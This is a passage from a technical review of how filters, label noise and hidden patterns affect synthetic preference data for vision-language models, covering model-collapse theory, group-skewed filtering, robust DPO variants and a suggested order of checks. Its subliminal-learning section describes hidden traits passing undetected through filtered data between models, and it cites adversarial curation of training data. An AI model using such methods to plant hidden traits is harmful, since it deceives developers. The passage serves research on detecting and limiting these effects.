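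Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 favored examples that are easy to learn from, and that Llama-3's preferences had little to do with the differences among Llama-2's summaries. Both models selected summaries by probability and did not check them against the articles. The result is therefore a warning against choosing a judge by how well it writes, but it doesn't support letting models grade themselves.

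### When is an imperfect filter good enough?

Researchers have studied this question mainly in connection with model collapse, the decline in performance that can occur when models train on generated data. Feng and colleagues analyze a simple case with two classes of examples. A generator labels a share $p$ of the examples wrongly, and a filter accepts a fraction $\phi$ of the correct labels and $\psi$ of the wrong ones. A new classifier then trains on what remains. With unlimited data, it becomes perfectly accurate if $p$ is below

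$$p^* = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

and gets every answer backward if $p$ is above it. The threshold is the point at which the filter keeps equal numbers of right and wrong labels, so that $(1-p)\phi = p\psi$. Without a filter it is 50%, as in the earlier derivation for reversed labels.

In the blind-spot example, $\phi$ is 0.85 and $\psi$ is 650/2,000, or 0.325, so the threshold is 72%. An initial error rate of 20% is below this threshold and so looks safe, but the theorem describes a filter by its average acceptance rates and assumes a simple linear classifier that cannot learn a separate rule for each kind of object.

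Filtering can strengthen a bias when the errors it misses are concentrated in one kind of object. Suppose all 500 errors the filter cannot detect involve glass objects, and only 300 good pairs do. The filter keeps all 500 bad pairs but only 255 of the good ones, so the wrong answer's share among glass objects rises from 62.5% to 66%. A vision-language model trained on the filtered pairs would learn to prefer the wrong answer for glass objects, even while its overall accuracy improved.

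The threshold is less sharp when data is limited. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, a classifier trained on examples selected by a weak filter did best with about 10,000 examples and got worse with more, probably because the extra data reinforced the filter's systematic mistakes.

In the eigenvalue task, a model trained on 10 million unfiltered examples was less accurate than the generator, which was trained on 200,000 correct ones. The team then tested filters that kept every accurate prediction and a random share of the inaccurate ones. The new model overtook the generator at a $p^*$ of about 0.65, when the filter still kept roughly 54% of the inaccurate predictions. Even a filter this weak was useful, but its mistakes were random by design, so the test did not cover filters that consistently miss the same kind of error.

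Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a filter with a systematic error. Their model estimates the coefficients $\theta$ of a linear equation that predicts $y$ from $x$. The verifier, which acts as the filter, has its own idea of the right coefficients, $\theta_c$, and accepts a generated data point if

$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c$$

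Here $r$ controls how strict the verifier is, and $\sigma_c$ allows for random variation in $y$. Filtering removes outlying points, which makes the estimate less variable but also pulls it toward $\theta_c$. A single round therefore helps if the reduction in variability outweighs the added bias.

If the model then repeatedly generates new data, filters it and retrains, it ends up at $\theta_c$, whether or not $\theta_c$ is correct. A stricter verifier only gets it there faster. For example, suppose the true value of a coefficient is 10, the verifier's value is 11 and the model starts at 7. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's value, the estimates are 7, 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75. The error shrinks from 3 to 0 in two rounds and then grows toward 1, so a test after the second round would not reveal the verifier's bias.

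The proof assumes that the data follow a linear model, that the true coefficients lie within the verifier's range, and that each round uses more synthetic data than the last, with no real data after the start. Yi and colleagues also tested filtering on a generator of handwritten digits that began with 500 real images. Over 40 rounds, filtering with a verifier trained on 60,000 real images greatly improved the generated digits, while training without a filter degraded them. With weaker verifiers, the improvement stopped early or reversed. *Spend Wisely* (2025) similarly found that performance on mathematical reasoning first improved and then declined with reward-based filtering and the same amount of data each round.

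The two theories are compatible. A classifier can tolerate many errors in the data because it only has to get the more common label right. However, any consistent error biases an estimate of a quantity, and repetition compounds that bias.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, examine selection of the best among several candidates. A judge picks one with a probability that grows with its reward $r(x)$, and the model retrains on the picks. With very many candidates, each round changes the probability of an example $x$ to

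$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

This is the acceptance-rate formula with $e^{r(x)}$ in place of the acceptance rate, so small preferences compound over repeated rounds. If two answer styles start out equally common and the judge gives one a reward 0.2 higher, that style makes up 55% of the answers after one round and 88% after ten.

In the long run, the only examples left are the highest-reward ones that the original model could produce. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution.

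Real data can hold this process back. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model drifts if the share of selected synthetic data is small enough, which means below 25% with four candidates per choice. But *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found, using small photos from CIFAR-10, that a limited amount of real data does not protect the model when someone selects the examples maliciously.

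None of these papers studies DPO on images, and a developer who filters a set of pairs and trains once creates no feedback loop. The results matter more for methods such as IRIS, in which each round's model generates and scores the next round's answers.

### Filters that reject some groups more often

A filter can accept some groups more often than others even when it uses no information about groups. Ferbach and colleagues generated images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and favored those that a classifier labeled with the most confidence, regardless of class. Because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, the class proportions became steadily more unequal over repeated rounds. They stayed roughly equal when real images made up two thirds of the training data. Yi and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the best 10% of images of each digit, since digits that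 are easy to generate would otherwise have dominated.

The most detailed study of an image-text filter, *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024), used web data. It applied a common CLIP filter to 12.8 million captioned images and kept the 30% whose image and caption matched best according to CLIP.

English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample, and 48% of them passed the CLIP filter. By the acceptance-rate formula, their share rose to about 57% of the captions kept, while only about 20% of captions in other languages passed. CLIP learned from English captions, so it scores other languages less reliably, and the filter in effect rejects some captions for their language rather than for a poor match with the image.

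Hong and colleagues also used Amazon's face-analysis software to sort about 11,000 images with one visible face. Images labeled male outnumbered those labeled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterward. The acceptance rates differed by only 3.8 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 25% for images labeled female and 29% for those labeled male, but this raised the male share from 58.7% to 62.1%. The team calls this exclusion amplification, because the group that starts with fewer images also loses a larger share of them.

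The pattern does not always hold. When the team grouped faces by race, images in the Black group passed most often, although the White group was far larger. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than those with other identity terms.

These figures rely on gender, age and race labels that software guessed, and such guesses are less accurate for some groups. The filter may also have been right to reject more images from one group, if those images came from websites with poorer captions. Acceptance rates show that the composition changed, but determining whether the discarded images were bad would require reviewing those from each group.

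Few developers publish the numbers needed for such a comparison, but Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) do in *VLBiasBench*, a test of social bias made from generated images. They first remove images that don't match their descriptions according to CLIP, then unsafe images and finally, by hand, images with visible faults. The table shows six of the eleven categories.

| Category | Images before | Images after | Rejected |
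|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender combined | 4,217 | 3,486 | 17% |
| Religion | 2,075 | 1,619 | 22% |
| Age | 3,796 | 2,687 | 29% |
| Race | 18,689 | 12,913 | 31% |
| Gender | 10,769 | 7,137 | 34% |
| Disability status | 1,252 | 689 | 45% |

The counts reported by Wang and colleagues suggest that the filter rejected disability images disproportionately. It rejected 563 of the 1,252 images, compared with about 380 expected at the overall rate of 31%, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Wang and colleagues attribute the high rate to the small number of images and conclude that the filter treated no category disproportionately. But a small number of images would make the rate less certain without tending to raise it.

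The manual stage is probably the cause, since the two automatic stages removed few images. Reviewers looked for distorted, fused or missing limbs, which image generators often draw by mistake. A picture of a person with an amputated arm might look like such a mistake. Generators may also draw wheelchairs and prostheses badly, in which case the rejections would be correct. The published counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

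A developer of preference pairs could publish the same table broken down by object, task and type of edit. If the filter passes 80% of edits to cups and 20% of edits to glass bowls, the model will train on four times as many cup edits as glass bowl edits, even if the developer generated equal numbers of each.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

Someone could in principle find the problems described so far by looking at the examples, but research on subliminal learning concerns patterns that people cannot see. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to be obsessed with, say, cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers, which contained no reference to cats, and it sometimes named cats as its favorite animal. The effect requires both models to start from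 the same base model.

A content filter cannot catch the trait, because every number sequence is a valid answer. The trait affects which of many valid numbers the first model picks, so traces of it are spread across the whole data set.

In November 2026, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov tested this with images in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, using Qwen models with two to seven billion parameters. They trained one copy of a model, the biased teacher, to choose a certain animal whenever it saw two animal photos. They trained a control teacher on the same photos to choose that animal only half the time.

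Both teachers then had to count the colored shapes in each picture and write eight numbers from a range that depended on the count, for example between 25 and 49 for four shapes. The filter kept a picture only if both teachers had counted correctly and followed every rule. Two students, both fresh copies of the original model, each trained on a different teacher's numbers.

In the test, each student chose one of six animal photos. The student of the biased teacher picked the target animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than the control student did. The gap varied with the animal, the model and how the teacher sampled its numbers. Students also acquired preferences for facial features, such as beards, and some of the wording the teacher used to explain its choices.

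Hatami and colleagues explain this by the starting point that the teacher and student share. Let $\Delta\theta_T$ be the direction training moved the teacher's weights, and $\delta\theta$ the small change that the numbers cause in the student's. If $\delta\theta^\top\Delta\theta_T > 0$, the two changes point partly the same way, and a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher. The changes from more examples can add up to a larger shift, but this is not guaranteed.

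Training on text alone can also change how a model processes images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained student copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on number sequences from teacher models that each favored one of 35 animals, colors, patterns, styles or objects. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated images shifted toward those of images of the teacher's topic. For animals and colors, the average shift was 0.8% of the distance between the topic and similar concepts after 10,000 sequences, and 5.4% after 100,000.

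When the team used a student model to interpret prompts for the image generator Qwen-Image, the generator drew the student's preferred animal somewhat more often. With a student trained on numbers from a teacher model with a strong preference for cats, the share of cats for the prompt "My favorite cute creature" rose by 8.9 percentage points. Colors and styles hardly changed. Students of a teacher with a strong aversion to cats also produced more cats, so the images seem to reflect the topic of the teacher's preference but not whether it was positive or negative.

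Neither team trained on preference pairs, so the strength of the effect under DPO is unknown. Amjith and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA in its title. The effect may therefore be weaker or absent when training updates the whole model.

Preference training can easily create the conditions for a hidden trait to pass from one model to another. A developer might fine-tune a model, have it generate the preference pairs, filter them, and then train a fresh copy of the original model on the pairs that remain. In VISA, the generator and the trained model belong to the same family but differ in size, so they do not share starting weights and there is less reason to expect a hidden trait to pass between them.

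## What can be done besides filtering?

A developer can keep all the pairs and either use a loss that limits the damage from wrong labels or correct the machine's labels with a small number of human ones. Neither method helps with the repeated bowls, because their labels are all correct. For patterns like that, the developer has to change how the pairs are made or how much weight each one gets in training.

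### A loss that discounts doubtful pairs

*Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* combines masked inputs with a new loss, NaPO. The team took questions and chosen answers from RLAIF-V's data and had LLaVA-1.5-7B answer each question twice, once with the image masked and once with the text masked. They added both answers to the data as extra rejected answers.

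In the paper's example, the photo shows a polar bear and the question is whether the bear is white. The model answers that the bear is brown when it isn't given the image, and describes the photo at length when it isn't given the question.

But the guess is right when the bear is brown, and the caption may be acceptable when the user asked for a description. DPO would still train the model to avoid both.

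For a pair with margin $z$, the NaPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NaPO}} = \frac{1-\sigma(z)^q}{q}$$

where $q$ lies between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, the loss approaches $-\log\sigma(z)$, which is DPO. At $q = 1$ it equals $1-\sigma(z)$, the mean absolute error. DPO's loss grows without limit as the margin becomes more negative, but NaPO's never exceeds $1/q$.

The weight of a pair with margin $z$ is how strongly training on the pair raises that margin. It is $1-\sigma(z)$ under DPO and $\sigma(z)^q(1-\sigma(z))$ under NaPO. Suppose an edit failed, so the photo still shows the red cup but the label favors "a bowl". After training on other pairs, the model gives this one a margin of −3. The table compares it with a correctly labeled pair whose margin is 1.

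| Loss | Loss on the failed edit | Weight of the failed edit | Weight of the correct pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.05 | 0.953 | 0.269 |
| NaPO, $q = 0.5$ | 1.56 | 0.207 | 0.230 |
| NaPO, $q = 1$ | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.197 |

Under DPO, the failed edit pushes 3.5 times as hard as the correct pair. With $q = 0.5$, it pushes slightly less hard.

This protection starts late because every margin is zero before the first step, so NaPO reduces all weights equally. It can give a wrong label less weight than the others only after the model has learned from other pairs to prefer the right answer. NaPO can also strengthen a bias. If the chosen answer is shorter in 95% of pairs, a model that has learned to favor short answers will have negative margins on many of the other 5%. NaPO then treats those pairs as likely mislabeled and lowers their weight, although they are the pairs that contradict the shortcut.

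### How NaPO sets q

The formula is $q = 1-\sigma(\alpha\psi)$, where $\psi$ is the average margin in the current batch, so all pairs of one type in a batch share the same $q$. For answers written without the image, $\psi$ uses the average log probability per token and $\alpha$ is 0.5. For answers written without the text, $\psi$ uses the total log probability and $\alpha$ is 0.01. A lower margin gives a higher $q$ and therefore more protection.

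This rule is based on 100 random examples that the team labeled by hand. Among answers written without the image, the per-token margin averaged −0.63 when the "bad" answer was actually acceptable and −0.21 when it was bad. The standard deviations were close to 0.3, so the two groups overlap. The team also seems to have measured plain log probabilities, whereas $\psi$ measures change from the reference model and starts at zero for every pair. Putting the two sample averages directly into the formula would still give a $q$ of 0.58 for the acceptable answers and 0.53 for the bad ones. Most of the protection must therefore come from the shape of the loss.

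For masked-text answers, which are written without the text, the total log probability mainly reflects length. Requests for a description have long chosen answers, and a caption is also an acceptable answer to them. The total may therefore track the type of question, and if so, it would not work on data with a different mix of questions. For answers written without the image, using the total instead of the per-token average lowered the language-prior score in the next table from 36.4 to 22.2, in a version trained without masked-text answers.

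### What NaPO changed

The full method applies DPO to the original pairs and NaPO to the masked ones, and weights the three losses by their margins. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first two columns are scores on VLind-Bench, a test of reliance on language priors and common sense; higher is better. The last column is the share of Object HalBench descriptions that include an invented object.

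| Training | Common sense | Language priors | Invented objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.6% |
| DPO, original pairs | 39.4 | 25.4 | 32.0% |
| NaPO, original pairs | 48.3 | 22.3 | 26.7% |
| DPO, original and masked pairs | 43.4 | 32.2 | 29.0% |
| Full method | 58.9 | 44.0 | 25.7% |
| Full method without the weighting | 50.0 | 38.2 | 27.7% |
| Full method, as much data as the original set | 51.3 | 40.9 | 28.3% |

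The version trained without extra data still beat DPO on the original pairs on every reported measure, so the amount of data alone does not explain the gain. The masked answers seem to have helped mainly with language priors. For invented objects, NaPO trained on the original pairs came within one percentage point of the full method.

The weighting is fragile. When the team also used NaPO for the original pairs, adding the weighting raised the rate of invented objects from 27.3% to 36.7%, and the paper doesn't explain why. The team also compared values of $\alpha$ on the same two benchmarks, which probably makes the results look better than they are. One version's language-prior score is 31.4 in one table and 41.4 in another, a difference as large as many of the gains.

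Language priors alone also don't easily explain an initial score of exactly 0.0, so some of the rise may come from another change, such as in the form of the answers. The full method beat DPO by 19.5 and 18.6 points on the smaller model, but by only 5.0 and 3.9 on LLaVA-1.5-13B, which started at 31.5 and 20.9.

### Losses that assume random reversals

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, study labels that are wrong at random with a known probability $e$. They compare two losses. Conservative DPO, which they credit to Eric Mitchell, treats every label as right with probability $1-e$:

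$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -(1-e)\log\sigma(z) - e\log\sigma(-z)$$

The same formula earlier described the effect of random reversals on the average loss. Here the developer adds the doubt deliberately, so that raising a pair's margin above $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$ does not lower its loss. This discourages the model from memorizing labels, but the added doubt comes on top of the real errors. If 40% of labels are reversed and $e$ is 0.4, the combined effect is the same as reversing 48% of labels, and the best margin falls from 0.41 to 0.08.

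Robust DPO subtracts the second term instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}} = \frac{-(1-e)\log\sigma(z) + e\log\sigma(-z)}{1-2e}$$

This loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels when averaged over random reversals, but the estimate is less stable. Chowdhury and colleagues show that, in a simplified model, robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO does with clean data, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% reversals, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

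One team reversed 40% of the preference labels in a set of text pairs, then used the pairs to train GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment model scored the results at 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for robust DPO, the same score as DPO trained on clean labels. The team knew the reversal rate because it had set it, but a developer working with real data has to estimate the rate or try several values.

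Both losses also apply the same $e$ to every pair, which fails for systematic errors. None of the repeated bowls has a reversed label, so the correct $e$ is 0 and both losses reduce to DPO. In the earlier example, 20% of all labels were wrong, but 62.5% of the labels for glass objects were. With $e = 0.2$, robust DPO divides the initial push by 0.6. For glass objects, this push is toward the wrong answer, so the model would start learning the error 1.7 times as fast as under DPO.

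*DeDPO* provides a direct comparison, though for models that generate images. The team trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Qwen's labels, which disagree with people's in about 20% of pairs, and on human labels with 20% reversed at random. The scores are PickScores, which estimate how much people would like the images.

| Source of labels | DPO | Conservative DPO | DeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 21.71 | 21.64 | 21.91 |
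| Human, 20% reversed | 21.49 | 21.62 | 21.72 |

Conservative DPO helped when labels were reversed at random but hurt when the labels came from Qwen, even though the error rates were about the same. The differences are small, but DeDPO's score had a standard deviation of only 0.008 across 15 test runs with different random seeds, which does not include variation between training runs. The comparison leaves out robust DPO.

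Ordinary DPO did better with Qwen's errors than with random ones. Qwen may have mislabeled mostly pairs whose two responses were similar in quality, where a wrong label does little harm. The harm from systematic errors evidently depends on which pairs they affect.

### Correcting machine labels with human ones

DeDPO gives all $N$ pairs a machine label and has people label a random $n$ of them as well. With $\ell$ for the loss on one pair, it minimizes

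$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \ell(\text{machine}) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{checked pairs}} \big[\ell(\text{human}) - \ell(\text{machine})\big]$$

The second sum estimates how much the machine labels distort the loss, and it is zero if they are all correct. If they are useless, the terms that use them cancel on average, leaving only the human labels.

Suppose the machine mislabels four similar glass pairs and a person checks one of them, so $N/n$ is 4. At the start of training, the three unchecked pairs each push 0.5 in the wrong direction, for a total of 1.5. The checked pair pushes 3.5 in the right direction, so the net push is 2.0, the same as from four correct labels.

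In the main experiment, people labeled 1,250 of 5,000 image pairs and Qwen labeled the rest.

| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL, a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1,250 human labels | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| DPO, human and Qwen labels | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| DeDPO, human and Qwen labels | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| DPO, 5,000 human labels | 21.88 | 22.84 |

DeDPO did about as well as DPO trained on four times as many human labels. On another data set the differences were smaller, and for Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary DPO on the mixed labels scored slightly higher than DeDPO (21.69 against 21.66).

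The team also replaced Qwen's labels with CLIP's near-random ones. In theory such labels add nothing, and with SDXL the score was 22.57, the same as with the human labels alone. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, DeDPO scored 21.90, almost as high as with Qwen's labels. Information in the labels can hardly explain that gain. The larger updates from checked pairs may have had a stronger training effect on the model.

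The machine labeler should not have trained on the human labels used to correct it. If it has, it will tend to agree with people on those pairs and still make mistakes on the rest, so the correction shrinks toward zero even though it is still needed. This may be why DeDPO improved the SDXL score by only 0.02 when the model being trained supplied the labels.

The method should carry over to vision-language models, because it changes only each pair's target label, and DPO's margin for answers can replace its margin for images. People would check a random sample of answers against the photos. They would probably agree with each other more often about whether a photo shows a bowl than about which picture is nicer. In *DeDPO*, some of Qwen's disagreements with people arose because people preferred photorealistic images even when the prompt asked for a painting.

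As with other relabeling, pairs with two false answers would remain. Human mistakes also have a larger effect when the sample is small. With 500 human labels for 100,000 pairs, each mistake is multiplied by 200.

### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li and colleagues address text shortcuts by changing the weights of the pairs. They train two reward models side by side, one with images and one without. Each pair's weight in the first model's training is

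$$w = \frac{\ell_{\text{text}}}{\ell_{\text{image}} + \ell_{\text{text}}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{text}}$ is the loss of the model without images and $\ell_{\text{image}}$ that of the model with them. If the wording gives the answer away, $\ell_{\text{text}}$ might be 0.05 and $\ell_{\text{image}}$ 0.30, for a weight of 0.14. If the wording is misleading and $\ell_{\text{text}}$ is 1.50, the weight is 0.83. The text-only model is not needed after training.

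This method raised accuracy on unfamiliar collections from 68.1% to 78.5%. Accuracy on familiar ones fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%, as expected of a model that relies less on a shortcut that works there. The RLHF-V reward model had lowered InternVL2-8B's MM-Vet score from 43.4 to 39.9, but with this method it raised the score to 44.5.

Li and colleagues' method gives more weight to pairs that contradict a text pattern, whether they are useful exceptions or labeling errors, while NaPO tends to give both less weight. DA-DPO's reweighting by difficulty also does not distinguish hard pairs from mislabeled ones. A developer whose data has both text patterns and labeling errors should therefore correct the labels before giving the exceptions more weight. Li and colleagues tested their method on reward models, not on DPO.

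### Building pairs without the shortcut

Li and colleagues consider it impractical to remove every shortcut from the data, because people may not notice some of them. Developers can still avoid the known ones. For example, VaPR matches the wording of its chosen and rejected answers, and S-VCO uses pairs of photos in which the chosen answer for one photo is the rejected answer for the other.

Nam and Jeong's method, ViPSy, takes both answers in each preference pair from the model being trained, so neither has another model's style. The model writes eight captions of a photo, and an image generator draws a picture from each. A judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, lists the objects that each picture shares with the photo and merges the lists. The model then describes the photo eight times with the merged list in its prompt, and the judge picks the descriptions that the photo supports best and worst. The prompt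 used in training omits the list.

The table shows the average of five hallucination measures from Object HalBench and AMBER for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Lower is better.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Before training | 25.24 |
| Full method | 3.72 |
| No object list | 7.14 |
| Object list from cropped copies of the photo | 4.76 |
| Answers written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.22 |
| Answers written by GPT-5 mini | 15.64 |
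| Answers written by Qwen3-VL-30B | 16.00 |

Having a stronger model write the answers did far more harm than leaving out the object list. The harm more likely came from answers that LLaVA would rarely produce itself than from text shortcuts. In the last three versions, one outside model presumably wrote both answers in a pair, so LLaVA could not have used the model's style to tell which was better. This ablation therefore does not show that ViPSy removes text shortcuts.

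Two other judges agreed with the default judge's choices in 95.8% and 98.4% of cases, but the judges could still share mistakes. Nam and Jeong acknowledge that the pairs can inherit biases from the judge and the image generator. Their main results also omit AMBER's measure of how many real objects the model names, so part of the improvement could come from naming fewer objects. The gains are smaller for newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for which the average fell from 9.48 to 8.16.

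ViPSy's pairs contain only original photos, but edited photos still carry traces of the editor. Brusini, Sbrolli and colleagues (2026), in *PolyGen*, tried to make such traces useless by drawing images from up to four generators, so that the images for a caption share only their content. They pretrained a CLIP-style model from scratch, without preference pairs. They trained every version in the table on 500,000 images.

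| Generators | Images per caption | Classification without examples | Finding an image from text | Simple classifier on image features | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.15 | 11.6 | 49.1 | |
| 4 | 1 | 8.92 | 12.8 | 48.9 | 6.2% |
| 1 | 4 | 9.56 | 14.8 | 49.8 | 14.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 9.86 | 16.1 | 48.9 | 19.0% |

Most of the 19.0% gain came from using several images per caption, which helped even with a single generator. Adding generators helped less and slightly lowered the simple classifier's accuracy. Brusini and colleagues suggest that such classifiers rely on textures and generator traces, which their method removes. Textures are a plausible explanation, but generator traces could hardly have helped with the test images, which are real photographs. On SugarCrepe++, a test of fine differences between captions, the score rose from 40.5 with two generators to 41.6 with three,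 then fell to 40.7 with four.

Using several image editors should weaken a cue specific to one of them, but it does not remove traces that all edited photos share and originals lack. A developer could give both photos such traces by editing the original too, for instance by replacing the red cup with another red cup. None of these experiments tests that idea.

### An order of checks

A developer should begin with a text-only test like Li and colleagues', which needs no new human labels. Near-perfect accuracy without images, as on POVID, is a clear warning that the text alone reveals the preferred answer, even if the pairs are balanced for length. If each of the same two answers is preferred once and rejected once, as in S-VCO, a text-only model can get only half of the pairs right. For other data, the remedy is to match the wording of the two answers, sample both from the model being trained,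 or reweight the pairs.

The next test is to train a small classifier to distinguish edited photos from originals using only the images. Both versions of a photo must be in the training set or both in the test set, so that the classifier can't rely on having been trained on the same scene. If it succeeds, the developer should check whether being edited predicts which photo is preferred in the data or which answer is correct. The developer should also test the classifier on an editor that wasn't used in training. If accuracy stays high, different editors leave a similar trace, and adding more of them will not be enough. If accuracy drops to chance, the trace is specific to one editor, and the PolyGen results from Brusini and colleagues give some reason to add others. This evidence is indirect, because PolyGen measured performance on other tasks, not whether its model could still recognize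 a generator.

Hand labeling should come last, because either of the first two tests may force the developer to rebuild the pairs. The sample has to be random and larger than NaPO's. If the true error rate is 20%, 100 labels give an estimate within about 8 percentage points, and 500 give one within about 3.5. If the errors are spread evenly over objects and types of edit, the developer can use their rate as $e$ in robust DPO. If they are concentrated, the results with Qwen's labels are evidence against using a single rate, and the human labels are better used as in DeDPO.

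Rare groups need extra labels. In the earlier example, 800 of 10,000 pairs involve glass, so a random sample of 500 would include about 40 of them. Their error rate of 62.5% would be uncertain by 15 points in either direction, so the developer couldn't be sure that most of the labels are wrong. If the developer labels more glass pairs, DeDPO's correction needs a separate multiplier for that group, because the correction's simple form assumes that every pair was equally likely to be checked.
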